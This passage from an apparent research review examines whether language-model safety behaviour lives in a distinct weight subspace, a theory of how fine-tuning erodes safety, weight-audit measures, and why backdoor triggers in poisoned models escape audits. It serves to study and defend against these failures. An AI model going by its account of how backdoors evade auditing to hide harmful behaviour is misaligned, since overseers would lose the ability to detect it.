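| Llama 2 7B | 20%; 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74; 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%; 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30; 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Both quarters contained about the same share of the update's squared Frobenius norm, but the top quarter usually had more effect on behavior. It preserved more of the harmful learning in all five models and more of the math learning in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make updates more effective regardless of what the model is learning.

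The strength of the two effects varied by model. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random quarter. For math, the figures were 40% and 30%. The top directions may therefore matter somewhat more for harmful learning in the larger models, but accuracy differences of one percentage point are too small to settle this.

In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the top alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but math accuracy fell faster. General knowledge scores stayed stable in the two Qwen models they checked, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 3% to 6%, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal explains the results.

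The alignment update might be the wrong place to look for a safety subspace. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the updates' subspaces overlap and compared the result with the overlap expected by chance. They used their version of the overlap metric for subspaces of different sizes, and repeated the comparison with subspaces ranging from only the strongest directions of each update to nearly the whole update.

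Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had a shared subspace, their updates should overlap the most. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The math and harmful updates overlapped most. Both started from the same weights and used the same training settings, which could raise their overlap regardless of the training data. However, in models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves with the same settings, the math and safety updates were the closest pair, which is harder to attribute to a shared starting point.

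These experiments do not directly refute LSSF or GuardSpace, which find their directions from activations on harmful prompts rather than from the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues also examined activations. Those for harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping subspaces, and those for two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those for math problems. They accept that moving activations along one direction can control refusals in a given model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable linear subspace reserved for safety. The two sides' results are compatible if a few directions are enough to restore refusals but also serve other purposes.

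### Updates that bend toward safety-sensitive directions

Even a correct map of the safety-sensitive directions may not be enough to protect them if, as Springer and colleagues argue, fine-tuning can bend toward them. Their theory requires three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix, computed on safety data, account for nearly all of the sensitivity. Their span is the sensitive subspace.
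- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient, g, has a component of at most ε in that subspace.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the parameters move, the gradient turns toward the sensitive subspace, at a rate of at least γ.

A model with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let x control an ordinary skill and y control safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the gradient lies entirely along x. Once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss, so y begins to grow too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If moving along y costs ½λy² in safety, the cost is

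λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the damage is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, the damage would have grown with t² and only quadrupled.

The general proof expands the path of the parameters as −tg + ½t²(∇g)g, plus smaller terms. In the sensitive subspace, the first term contributes at most εt and the second at least γt²/2, so the lower bound is uninformative until t exceeds 2ε/γ. The theorem also has an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and so roughly as t³. This error could exceed the t⁴ term early in training, so the quartic law also requires assuming that the error is negligible.

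Springer and colleagues say null-space projection protects only temporarily unless someone keeps updating the projection, because the sensitive directions change. This objection is weaker for GuardSpace on the prompts it samples, because its projector constrains the update throughout training, so curvature cannot change the layer's output on those inputs. The theory raises a more serious concern about harmful prompts outside the sample.

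The experiments test only part of the theory. For the first condition, Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients of 100 safe answers to 4,096 dimensions and found a few dominant eigenvalues. If each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was inevitable. They did not compute the curvature coupling, and in their main experiments they did not track whether damage grew with the fourth power of training time.

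In their tests, fine-tuning also did not always make a model more harmful. LoRA training on 100 math problems or on dialogue summaries left Llama 3.2 3B with a harmfulness score of 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before. Full fine-tuning on the same math problems raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, even though harmless datasets had substantially lower Fisher-based scores than harmful ones.

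### Choosing a weight measure

The available measures answer different questions, and an auditor can combine them.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update size | How much the weights changed | Which behavior changed |
| Subspace overlap of W and W + ΔW | Whether the leading subspaces moved | Changes within those subspaces or outside them |
| Singular vectors of ΔW | The directions that training changed most | Behavior that depends on weaker directions |
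| Principal angles between two updates | Directions that a reference update lacks | Whether those directions are harmful |
| Cosine with a trait update | Movement toward or away from a known example of the trait | The same trait reached through other weights |
| Fisher-weighted size of ΔW | The approximate effect on chosen prompts | Effects on other prompts, or of large updates |

The first two measures can detect a change but give little information about its content. The next three can help identify what changed, but they require labeled inputs, a clean reference or a model trained to show the trait. The last comes closest to predicting a behavioral shift, but it depends entirely on the choice of prompts.

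Weight analysis can therefore help an auditor decide which inputs to test. After decomposing ΔW, the auditor can search for conversations that produce extreme activations along each direction, then compare the base and fine-tuned models' replies. This works for emoji or refusals because they occur in ordinary conversations. As Zhong and Raghunathan point out, it can't uncover a backdoor before release if none of the conversations contains the trigger. A monitor could still flag the trigger when someone first uses it.

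The behavioral test also has to examine whole replies. Zhong and Raghunathan compared one poisoned model's first-token probabilities across types of prompt. Harmful requests with the trigger looked much more like harmless requests than like harmful requests without the trigger, because the model often began its answers to the first two with "Sure" and its refusals with "Sorry". Only the rest of the reply would show whether the model was helping with something harmless or harmful.
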